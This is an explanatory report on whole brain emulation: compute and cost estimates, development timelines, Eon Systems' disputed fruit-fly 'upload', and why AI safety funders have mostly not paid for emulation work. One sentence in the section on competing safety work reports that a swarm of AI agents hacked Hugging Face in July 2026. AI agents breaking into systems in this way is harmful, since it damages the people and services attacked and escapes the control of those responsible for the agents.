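Binder's central estimate is that running one emulated person at human speed would take about 20,000 high-end AI chips (H100s). At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

Memory determines the number of chips. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer must keep the state of each one in fast memory even when it is inactive. Binder calculates that this takes about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need about 44,000 H100s. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce that to 20,000 or even 10,000, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still behave properly afterwards. The estimate assumes that the computer updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If it had to update every synapse at every step, it would need 400,000 to a million chips.

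Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but with the simplest possible neurons. Binder's neurons are more detailed and can learn, and Binder reaches the same figure only by assuming several reductions in the computation needed. With Schons's simple neurons, a mouse brain would need about 20 chips, which would cost $40 an hour at Binder's price.

If an emulation ran at five times human speed on the same chips, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000. Binder compares this with about $200 an hour for a senior human professional. He also quotes a forecast that the world's computing power would equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of that could run only 20 emulations.

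Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect a lower price. *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* shows an estimate of about $5,300 per hour of subjective time, with a range from $90 to $236,000. The estimate is for when the first emulation arrives, perhaps decades from now. If computing gets much cheaper by then, $5,300 will buy a far larger machine than the one Binder describes, so the forecasters may be assuming a more demanding model.

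### Schons's dates

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a fish larva or fruit fly in three to eight years. If that works, a first convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

Schons calls these dates optimistic and says either project could easily cost ten times as much. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the end of the century. The estimated cost of a human emulation is also lower than Schons's $100 billion estimate for a first human connectome, even though the emulation would need a connectome. The connectome figure uses today's prices, so the two estimates are compatible only if equipment and storage become much cheaper.

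Schons expects the first models, even if they arrive on this schedule, to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any particular person's memories or personality. Such models would be enough for a lot of neuroscience, but they would disappoint people who hope to survive as emulations and wouldn't provide the copies of trusted researchers that some AI safety proposals depend on.

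Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) shows an estimate of November 2073 and a 1 percent chance that emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

AI could shorten all these timelines, but Schons doubts it will do so as much as people familiar with recent AI progress might expect. An emulation project has dozens of steps that must happen in order, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Binder, who expects a human emulation only a year or so after AGI, thinks AGI will remove nearly every obstacle except the physical ones. Both expect the laboratory work to be slow, but Binder expects much less of it.

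### What more money could speed up

Zanichelli and colleagues list projects that a funder could support at different scales.

| Budget | Examples |
|---|---|
| About $1 million | An organisation to coordinate the field, or recordings to fill gaps in the data on worms, flies and fish |
| About $10 million | A map of 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or recordings and scans of 5 to 20 individual insects |
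| About $100 million | An insect-scale emulation, or a first mouse connectome |
| About $1 billion | A mouse emulation, or partial human connectomes |
| $10 billion or more | A human emulation, built by governments, philanthropists and companies together in a decade or more |

Extra money would probably help most with emulating small animals. The project to both record and map a single zebrafish brain has cost more than $10 million since 2019, but repeating it should cost much less. With about $100 million, researchers could collect many such datasets and find out which biological details improve a model. They need to know that before they can budget sensibly for a mouse or human emulation.

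More money can also speed up imaging. If 16,000 microscopes would take a year to scan a human brain, 64,000 could do it in three months. But preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many people work on it, and money can't make cultured neurons mature faster. A team that discovers a mistake in its mouse model also has to repeat some of the work.

Binder thinks the emulation field receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, so a billion-dollar gift would equal decades of funding at the current rate. He still doubts that it would produce human emulation before AGI, which he expects before even Schons's optimistic date. Closing that gap might take spending on the scale of the AI industry's, and no philanthropist has that much money.

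For that reason, Binder estimates how much spending now would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI arrives. If AGI is five years away, he estimates that an extra $100 million would shorten the wait by about nine days. He expects everyone else in the field to spend $250 million in the meantime, and guesses that all the work together would save one month, with the extra $100 million responsible for about 30 percent of that. If AGI is 20 years away, the field would save three months, but the $100 million would be only 3 percent of the spending and would save about three days. A billion dollars would save about two weeks.

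These results depend almost entirely on how much of today's work would still be useful after AGI. Binder assumes very little would be, because AGI could do better research far more quickly. He also thinks the slowest stage, working out the rules by which neurons behave and change, can't usefully begin until AI is close to AGI.

His own cost estimates suggest that money could do more. He allows 3 to 12 months for that stage after AGI, mostly because neurons grow slowly, and he prices a million plasticity measurements at about $100 million. If researchers made the right million measurements in advance, they could save months rather than days. Growing and stimulating neurons doesn't require AGI, but choosing the right experiments might, and a badly chosen set would save no time. For a few million dollars, a funder could test this by paying for 10,000 measurements on some of the neurons and checking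 whether the resulting rules predict how the others change.

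## Who has paid for emulation work, 2016 to 2026

Nobody has yet paid for emulation on the scale these estimates call for. Most of the money that has helped the field came from funders with other aims, such as treating brain diseases or speeding up neuroscience in general.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts for expansion microscopy

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) is a large American funder of scientific research and AI safety work. In March 2016 it recommended a gift of $2.97 million to Edward Boyden's group at MIT, which had recently invented expansion microscopy. A second gift, of $3 million over two years, followed in 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — Synthetic Neurobiology Group* (2018). Both gifts were part of its science funding rather than its work on AI.

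The idea came from Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Boyden wanted at least $20 million to map the brains of small mammals, possibly starting with the Etruscan shrew. A second adviser, Chris Somerville, thought the technical risks were acceptable but wanted the group to show it could overcome them before anyone paid for the whole program. The 2016 gift therefore had four more limited goals:

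- swell brain tissue more than 20-fold in each direction, up from fourfold
- write software to trace neurons in light microscope images
- find a way to cut the soft, expanded tissue into thin sections
- tell neurons apart using coloured proteins or genetic barcodes

Researchers have since passed the expansion target, but cutting large expanded samples was still an unsolved problem in 2024, and nobody has yet barcoded a whole brain.

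Open Philanthropy estimated that mapping a mouse brain with existing methods would cost about $1 billion, and hoped the group could reduce that to tens of millions. It thought cheaper maps might help researchers understand Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, and rule out many theories of how neural circuits work. It also thought other funders were unlikely to support such a speculative project. It did not give emulation as a reason for funding the project. Its main worry was that it had chosen the project on Amodei's recommendation without systematically comparing it with others.

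Someone did argue that faster brain mapping might leave less time for AI safety research, or push AI towards brain-inspired designs that would be harder to manage. The 2011 workshop and Bostrom had made essentially the same argument about neuromorphic AI. Open Philanthropy said the argument had no influence on the decision. It considered the argument highly speculative and thought someone could plausibly argue that the research would reduce the risk instead. Amodei's view that neuroscience would have little effect on AI was an intuition rather than an analysis, but it has held up well so far, since recent AI progress has owed little to brain research.

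Open Philanthropy hoped that early success would attract more conventional funders. A US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant to Boyden for expansion microscopy began in July 2017, and NIH's *Expansion Microscopy* lists an award of $593,223 for fiscal year 2024. Open Philanthropy's gift may have helped attract this grant, but NIH might have funded the project anyway. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation it works with, also helped pay for a later version of the technique that ordinary biology laboratories can use, according to the McGovern Institute's *A new method makes high-resolution imaging more accessible*. Another project with Boyden studies why some people resist Alzheimer's disease, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — Alzheimer’s Disease Research*.

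### Smaller sums for emulation itself

When donors have mentioned emulation directly, they have mostly paid for planning and reports. The Fieldcrest Foundation funded the 2025 report on the state of the field, with help from Foresight Institute. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote it partly to attract new people to the field. They list AI alignment as a motive for emulation, after basic science and testing medical treatments.

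Foresight has a clearer safety motive. It gave $6,000 in prizes at its 2023 workshop and has since offered larger grants under the heading "neurotechnology for safe AI". The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety, invested $550,000 in Nectome, but the money paid for brain preservation, which helps people wait for emulation and does not speed up its development.

### Eon Systems and its virtual fly

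Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, is trying to build emulations directly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, spoke at Foresight's 2023 workshop. The company lists Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson and the geneticist George Church among its advisers.

In early March 2026 Eon's co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fruit fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. On 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", a claim that millions of people saw.

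Two days later the company explained how it had made the fly, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined existing models of a fly's brain and body into a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through a model of about 140,000 neurons.
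3. The software reads a few neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the body. One sets forward speed, for example, and two others control turning.
4. Separate programs turn those commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The brain model came from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). Philip Shiu now works at Eon. The model treats each neuron as a simple leaky store of charge. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the charge of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The paper's version had 127,400 neurons.

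| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and synapse counts | Electron microscope images of a real fly's brain |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Software predictions of its neurotransmitter |
| Effect of a single synapse | One adjustable number for the whole brain |
| Shape of the body, with 87 joints | X-ray scan of a real fly |
| Leg movements for walking | Programs trained to imitate walking flies |
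| How strongly tastes and dust activate the brain | Set by hand |
| How brain activity changes speed and turning | Set by hand |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

The uploaded fly can't learn because its connections never change. Synapse counts set the strength of each connection at the start, and firing changes only the charge in each neuron. The fly would form no lasting memory of where to look for food, however often it found some in the same place. Andregg acknowledged this when he announced the upload.

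### What the accuracy figure measured

Andregg didn't explain the 91 percent, but it matches a result in the 2024 paper. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron in the part of the fly brain that controls feeding, and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did, which is 91 percent. Four of the other 95 types also did, so the model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95 percent. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of Wissner-Gross's announcement, gives 95 percent for the earlier model.

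If these are the sources of the two figures, both describe a bodiless brain model's predictions of a single movement, not the virtual fly's behavior. The 95 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because only 14 of the 106 types made the fly lift its proboscis, and a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87 percent. More informatively, the model correctly predicted the movement for 10 of those 14 types and wrongly predicted it for only one of the others.

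The 2024 work is still good evidence that wiring matters. When Shiu and colleagues simulated the taste of sugar, a neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time with the real connection strengths. After they shuffled the strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

The model's mistakes are also useful. It failed to predict that one type of inhibitory neuron triggers feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a real fly this type silences another inhibitory neuron that normally holds back the feeding circuit. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something activates them, so there is no activity to suppress. Another type that the model missed seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

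### The neuroscientists' objections

The main complaint was that most of what impressed viewers came from the body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay on the demonstration, points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Eon simulated none of them. Its walking program could already move six legs, so the brain model only had to signal whether to go forward or turn. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward could have produced much the same video.

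The glowing brain beside the fly was misleading too. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the activity it showed came from a separate model of the visual system. Eon called that model's contribution "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

In response to Eon, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network between them until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports the result, which shows that realistic walking isn't evidence of a realistic brain. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus said that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might also produce a walking fly.

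Brunton's experiment differs from Eon's in how the brain was linked to the body. According to the review of *The digital sphinx* in the journal eLife, her team trained the link, which allowed it to compensate for the wrong brain. Eon says it set its link by hand. But Eon's fly could rely on a walking program, so the objection still applies. Eon could test the objection by shuffling the brain's connections, as Shiu did in 2024, and checking whether the virtual fly still groomed and fed at the right moments.

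Other scientists objected to the lack of evidence. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that Eon should have compared the virtual fly with real flies using clearly defined measures. In the same article, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain.

The company's replies differed in tone. Andregg stood by the claim, said there are different levels of uploading, and told The Verge that his team thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense". The demonstration provides no evidence that it was conscious. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon was more cautious than either of them in its technical post, where it warned that the results don't prove that structure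 alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

Shiu's description is the fairest. Connecting the two models was useful engineering that gives researchers something to improve. But the result was far from a tested emulation by the standards of the 2025 report, which Shiu co-wrote. Those standards include checks on behaviour and on how a model responds when researchers disturb its neurons.

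### Eon's reasons and its money

Andregg gives AI safety as a reason for emulation. In the thread announcing the fly, he contrasted opaque AI systems from a few laboratories with uploaded people who would keep their own values and could think fast enough to keep up with AI. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Head of AI Research / Engineering*, Eon Systems also promised to develop the technology in a "safe, secure and trustworthy manner".

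But the same thread lists discovering the brain's "intelligence algorithms" as another benefit, which is the kind of discovery Benson-Tilsen fears. The job advertisement describes training emulations by machine learning on huge amounts of brain data, so his concern is more relevant to Eon than to a project that only maps wiring.

Untapped Ventures invested in Eon as part of a $3.5 million seed round led by the technology company Protocol Labs. It hoped that emulation would help treat brain diseases, explain consciousness and "accelerate AI development", but didn't mention AI safety. Its announcement also described the mouse brain as already mapped, although researchers had mapped only about a cubic millimetre of one. This error is a reason to be cautious about treating investment as a sign of technical progress.

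The money is also small for Eon's ambitions. The Verge reported in March 2026 that Eon wanted to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. Eon's seed round is about a third of one percent of the $1 billion that Schons expects a first convincing mouse emulation to cost. Brain-inspired AI attracts far more money. Flourish's $500 million is more than 140 times Eon's seed round, and its investors include Lux Capital and Alphabet's venture arm, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026).

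### The size of the field

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues thought the total was probably no more than 5,000 even counting people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Binder guesses that the field's funding is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

The figure of 500 people and Binder's funding guess may not cover the same work. Schons budgets $150,000 a year for each member of staff. At that rate, $25 million would pay for about 170 people, with nothing left for microscopes or computers. If the field has close to 500 people, many of them must be part-time, volunteers or paid by ordinary neuroscience projects. Emulation also depends on research that neither figure fully includes. For example, the male fly map came from a decade-long partnership between Google Research and Janelia, which belongs to the Howard Hughes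 Medical Institute, a medical research charity.

AI safety probably accounts for a small share of the money. Eon's seed round and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's investment in Nectome total about $4 million, which would be a fifth of one year's funding if the field receives $20 million a year. Counting all of that as one year's safety spending overstates the share, because Eon's investors had other reasons to invest, Nectome preserves brains rather than emulating them, and the companies would normally spend the money over several years. Foresight's grants and any safety motive behind the 2025 report would add something, but a realistic share may well be under 10 percent.

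The total would be much larger if it included Astera's $1 billion for brain-inspired AGI, which Astera's co-founder hopes will be safe and aligned. But that money funds the kind of AI that critics of emulation research most want to avoid.

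## Why the major AI safety funders have mostly declined

The main AI safety funders have paid for very little emulation work, but none appears to have published a formal refusal. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund made small grants until it closed. Their grant records show what they supported, but outsiders mostly have to guess why they didn't support more.

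### The grant record

Coefficient Giving's main contribution to brain mapping is the $5.97 million it gave Edward Boyden's group in two science gifts, when it was called Open Philanthropy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. At that rate, the two gifts equal about one day of its giving.

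SFF, which invested in Nectome, distributed $21.1 million in 89 grants in its 2024 round, about $15 million of it for work on AI. No recipient's name refers to emulation, connectomics or brain preservation. Foresight Institute received $51,000 in general support, which it could spend on emulation workshops or any of its other work.

SFF has no single position on emulation that would explain this. According to Granted AI, a grants directory that reproduces the fund's FAQ, SFF's assessors are a changing group, guided by Tallinn's priorities but free to support other work. The funder and the assessors estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). An emulation group could therefore fail in one round and succeed in the next. Andrew Critch's support for Nectome doesn't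 show that other assessors favour emulation, and Tallinn's doubts in 2019 about using it to keep up with AI don't bar assessors from funding it.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a smaller scale, reporting 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Fifty-two recipients asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, so a small emulation project could be among them. But those grants averaged only $27,000 and totaled $1.41 million, too little to include a large program. EA Funds, which ran the fund, has since replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

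Grant lists also leave out rejections. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down more than 60 percent of applications in the period that Bergal and colleagues covered, and outsiders can't tell how many of the rejected applications, if any, were about emulation. Some funders may never have received an emulation proposal to decline.

### What the funders have said

The table ranks five possible reasons for the lack of funding by how much they should matter to a funder that cares only about AI safety. The order is a judgement about the arguments and doesn't show which of them influenced any particular grant-maker.

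| Possible reason | What the funders have published | Who has applied it to emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation would come too late | Only general statements about fast AI progress | Binder |
| Money would speed it up very little | No known statement | Binder |
| The research might speed up AI | Open Philanthropy considered this for brain mapping in 2016 and set it aside | The 2011 workshop, Bostrom, Benson-Tilsen |
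| It might hurt a funder's reputation | General remarks about unusual causes | Mostly an inference |
| Few teams could use large grants | No known statement | Binder |

Damon Binder, whose memo supplies most of these arguments, works at Coefficient Giving, but on its biosecurity team, according to *Damon Binder*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The memo presents his own views, not Coefficient's policy. It also appeared in 2026, so it can't explain what funders decided over the previous decade. Binder is familiar with the subject, since he used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2008 roadmap.

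### Too late, and hard to speed up

Timing is the most serious problem. Binder thinks AGI will probably arrive long before even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. He exaggerates when he writes that everyone who has thought about the question seems to see little overlap between the two timelines, because some participants in Foresight's workshops roughly guessed that a human emulation might take only five or ten years.

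Binder doubts that a funder's money could improve the long odds. Hiring and training people and building laboratories take years, so he expects basically no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. He thinks the most valuable work would be on plasticity rules, but that most of it has to wait for AI close to AGI.

Binder also warns that a finished mouse connectome might be useless if the team hadn't labelled the right molecules, and that nobody can know which molecules those are before working out the rules of plasticity. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for plasticity experiments before the map, although the map would then be finished closer to the arrival of AGI.

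Emulation also competes with other AI safety work for funding. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The following July a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Research like Redwood's applies to AI systems that already exist, while emulation is a thirty-year project whose safety value depends on finishing it before others build advanced AI, which is a ten-year project.

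### Side effects, reputation and a shortage of teams

The worry that emulation research might speed up AI is the only one of the five reasons that a major funder is known to have publicly weighed against a brain-mapping grant, and it didn't change the funder's decision. Funders may take the worry more seriously now that many of them expect AGI sooner, but they haven't said so.

The role of reputation is harder to assess. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "being weird is a cost", but also that funding unusual causes is a natural and healthy role for philanthropy. Coefficient funds work on shrimp welfare, and it began funding AI safety when many people found that strange, so strangeness alone probably wouldn't rule out emulation. A funder might still be wary of headlines like the ones that preceded MIT's break with Nectome.

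Good Ventures' decision to narrow its giving in 2024 is easy to read too much into. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune has provided most of the money Coefficient has given away. It left a handful of areas making up less than 5 percent of its annual grants and decided that by default it wouldn't enter new causes in the near term. It also chose not to fund research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz explained that every cause takes some of his energy as well as money, and that this is harder to justify when he isn't convinced by the cause.

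The 2024 announcement didn't mention emulation. An emulation program would presumably have counted as a new cause, but there is no sign that anybody proposed one to Good Ventures. Research on the moral status of digital minds is also quite different from trying to build a digital mind. By October 2025 Good Ventures was open to funding that research again, and to considering a few other areas, including futurism, case by case.

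A funder with a large budget would also struggle to find enough teams. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the field, and Coefficient's single grant to Redwood was probably larger than the field's total annual funding. Until recently, a grant-maker would have had trouble judging a proposal. When Schons and Isaak Freeman began writing an article about emulation in November 2024, they found they had no basis for half their claims, because the roadmaps were out of date and much current knowledge existed only in private conversations. They therefore helped produce the 2025 report.

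A shortage of teams can also be a reason to give. When Open Philanthropy made its 2016 gift, its working hypothesis was that funding a field with few teams can raise new research questions and make it easier for other scientists and funders to join. That is a good reason to fund fellowships and small projects but a weaker one to fund a $100 million program, and if AGI is near, there isn't enough time for a field to grow this way. Foresight already makes grants at the smaller scale, with $1 million to $1.2 million a year for three subjects, one of which is neurotechnology and emulation.

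### Binder's estimate of value for money

Binder estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would reduce existential risk at a rate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, a measure used to compare projects that reduce such risk. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

He assumes that emulations could affect the outcome only if AGI has arrived or nearly arrived, governments have agreed to a moratorium on further AI development, and researchers use the pause to build emulations. Without a moratorium, he thinks, AI would be so far ahead by the time emulations were ready that they would make no difference. He therefore calculates how much the $100 million would improve the odds of finishing emulations before the moratorium collapses.

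Suppose the moratorium has the same chance, h, of collapsing in any month, and that emulations take T months to build. The chance that the moratorium lasts that long is e^(−hT). Finishing Δ months sooner changes the outcome only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those Δ months, and the chance of that is roughly:

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, meaning that the moratorium lasts, on average, exactly as long as the building work. Extra money makes less difference if the moratorium is much more fragile, because it would collapse before anyone could finish even with the money, or much more stable, because researchers would have time to finish without it.

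Binder assumes that T is 12 months and that Δ, the time $100 million would save, is 0.3 months. The best case is then 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent. Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, he reduces this to 0.3 percent and multiplies it by his other guesses.

| Input | Binder's figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that the time saved gets emulations finished before the moratorium collapses | 0.3% |
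| Chance that emulations are useful in principle | 10% |
| Chance that the world can sustain a moratorium, if they are | 10% |
| Risk removed if emulations arrive in time | 1,000 basis points |
| Result for $100 million | 0.03 basis points |
| Result per billion dollars | 0.3 basis points |

On these figures, $100 million would have about one chance in 330,000 of preventing an existential catastrophe.

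Smaller investments score better because Binder expects the first few million dollars to do the most good.

| Investment | Time saved | Total risk removed | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 0.015 basis points | 1.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.03 basis points | 0.3 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.05 basis points | 0.05 |

The first tenfold increase in funding only doubles the time gained, and the second less than doubles it. Binder thinks $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion clearly isn't.

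The score for $10 million is the least well supported. For $100 million, Binder credited the investor with its share of the one month that the whole field would save, which came to 0.3 months. By the same method, a $10 million investor's share would be about 4 percent, or 0.04 months, and the score would be about 0.4 instead of 1.5. The higher score is right only if early money is several times more productive than average. That could be true of a well-chosen grant, such as a pilot study of plasticity rules, but not of every small grant.

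The estimate also includes only benefits, leaving out the 0.8 days by which Binder thinks $100 million would bring AGI forward. That is a tiny change, but the estimated benefit is so small that losing 0.8 days would cancel it if an extra year before AGI would reduce existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI would expect a much larger reduction from an extra year. Both estimates are too rough to show that the investment would do harm, but together they give a safety funder little reason to make it.

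### Changing the inputs

Binder multiplies his inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The table varies one input at a time for the $100 million investment.

| Change | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Binder's own figures | 0.3 |
| The moratorium lasts as long as would be most helpful | 0.9 |
| The chance of a moratorium is 50% instead of 10% | 1.5 |
| The chance that emulations are useful is 50% instead of 10% | 1.5 |
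| The money saves three months instead of nine days | 3 |
| Emulations remove 100 basis points of risk instead of 1,000 | 0.03 |

The time saved is probably the easiest of these to investigate, because a pilot study of plasticity rules could suggest whether $100 million of measurements would save months or only days. How much risk emulations would remove is much harder to estimate, and Binder calls his figure of 1,000 basis points generous.

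The chance of a moratorium may have risen in 2026. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

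These calls make government limits on AI more likely, but the leading proposal is much weaker than the moratorium in Binder's calculation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and he opposed a general pause. Emulations would take about a year. If a moratorium lasted three months on average, with the same chance of collapse each month, it would have less than a 2 percent chance of lasting twelve. Doubling Binder's 10 percent to allow for the change in mood would give 0.6 basis points per billion dollars, less than half his estimate for a $10 million investment.

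### Long timelines and lasting pauses

Advocates of emulation can reply that the calculation assumes the least favourable case, in which AGI arrives first and soon. Their argument is much stronger if AGI is decades away or if governments stop its development for a long time.

Long AGI timelines could change the answer a lot because emulation might then come first without a moratorium. Suppose AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving in any given year around 2050, and $100 million would bring human emulation forward from late 2050 to the middle of the year. The money would then have a 1 percent chance of making emulation arrive before AGI. Using Binder's figures for whether emulations are useful and how much risk they would remove, the investment would reduce risk by 10 basis points per billion dollars, more than 30 times his estimate.

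Someone who expects AGI much sooner would put a far lower probability on it first arriving around 2050. If that probability is 0.05 percent a year, the same calculation gives 0.25, close to Binder's result. Two people who agree about emulation can therefore disagree by a factor of 40 about the value of funding it, only because they expect AGI at different times. The calculation also favors emulation by assuming that the first emulations would remove a lot of risk even if AGI followed a few months later, when there might be only a handful of them and each would be very expensive to run.

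A lasting pause that begins after AGI, as in Binder's scenario, could make emulation more valuable, because emulations would be more likely to arrive in time, but less urgent to fund now. If the moratorium lasts 30 years on average, there is only a small chance that it would collapse during the nine days that $100 million saves, and the score falls to about 0.08.

If the pause begins before AGI, researchers will have to work without AGI's help, and emulation might take 30 years instead of one. In Binder's formula, the best case depends on the share of the wait that the money removes. Saving 0.3 months removes 2.5 percent of a one-year wait, and the same share of a 30-year wait is nine months. An investment of $100 million might well save more than nine months, since it equals several years of the field's current funding.

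If it saved two years, the score would be about 0.8 basis points per billion dollars, with the other inputs and the discount for imperfect timing unchanged. But governments are much less likely to sustain a pause for 30 years than for one. If the chance of a 30-year pause were 2 percent instead of 10, the score would drop to about 0.16.

A long pause would also give other people time to use what emulation researchers discover. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes accepts that emulation could come before brain-like AGI if a giant project had unlimited time and perfect secrecy. Otherwise, he expects researchers to learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms for somebody to build brain-like AGI first. A pause would provide time but not secrecy, so for the case to work, governments would have to be able to enforce a ban on AGI while scientists published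 discoveries that made the ban easier to break.

Advocates have a reasonable case for funding emulation if they expect AGI to take several decades, or if they expect a long pause that could hold despite new discoveries about the brain. A funder that expects AGI within ten years, with only short delays, has little reason to agree.

### The new AI fortunes

Much more money may soon be available. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger says that spending a tenth of that each year would come to roughly $40 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

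Growing AI wealth has probably affected Coefficient already. Berger said that by late summer 2026 it had spent more than twice as much that year as in all of 2025. He expects much of the new money to come from individual Anthropic donors but said he had basically no idea how much they would give. There is no public sign yet that any of it has gone to emulation, though as of early December Anthropic had been a public company for only a few weeks.

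The budget of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shows no similar jump. SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million in its 2025 round (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). For 2026 it estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million, according to Granted AI, including $10 million to $20 million for the main track (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*). It also planned theme rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, with specialist assessors, for applicants who might not have found support before. One of these, HSEE, has "empowerment" in its title and might suit an emulation project, but it's unclear whether emulation qualifies.

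New money could help emulation even if nobody changes their mind about it. A funder with ten times as much to spend may have to accept less valuable projects, unless good opportunities grow just as fast. An investment that scores 0.3 basis points per billion dollars might then qualify, although a $1 billion program at 0.05 would still score only a sixth of that. Funders could also support brain mapping for medical reasons, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016. The OpenAI Foundation, which Smith expects to be one of the two main channels for the new money, has hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease.

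A single enthusiastic donor could make a bigger difference than any of this. One thousandth of $40 billion is $40 million a year, probably more than the whole emulation field receives now, and the donor could spend it on emulation without first persuading Coefficient or SFF.
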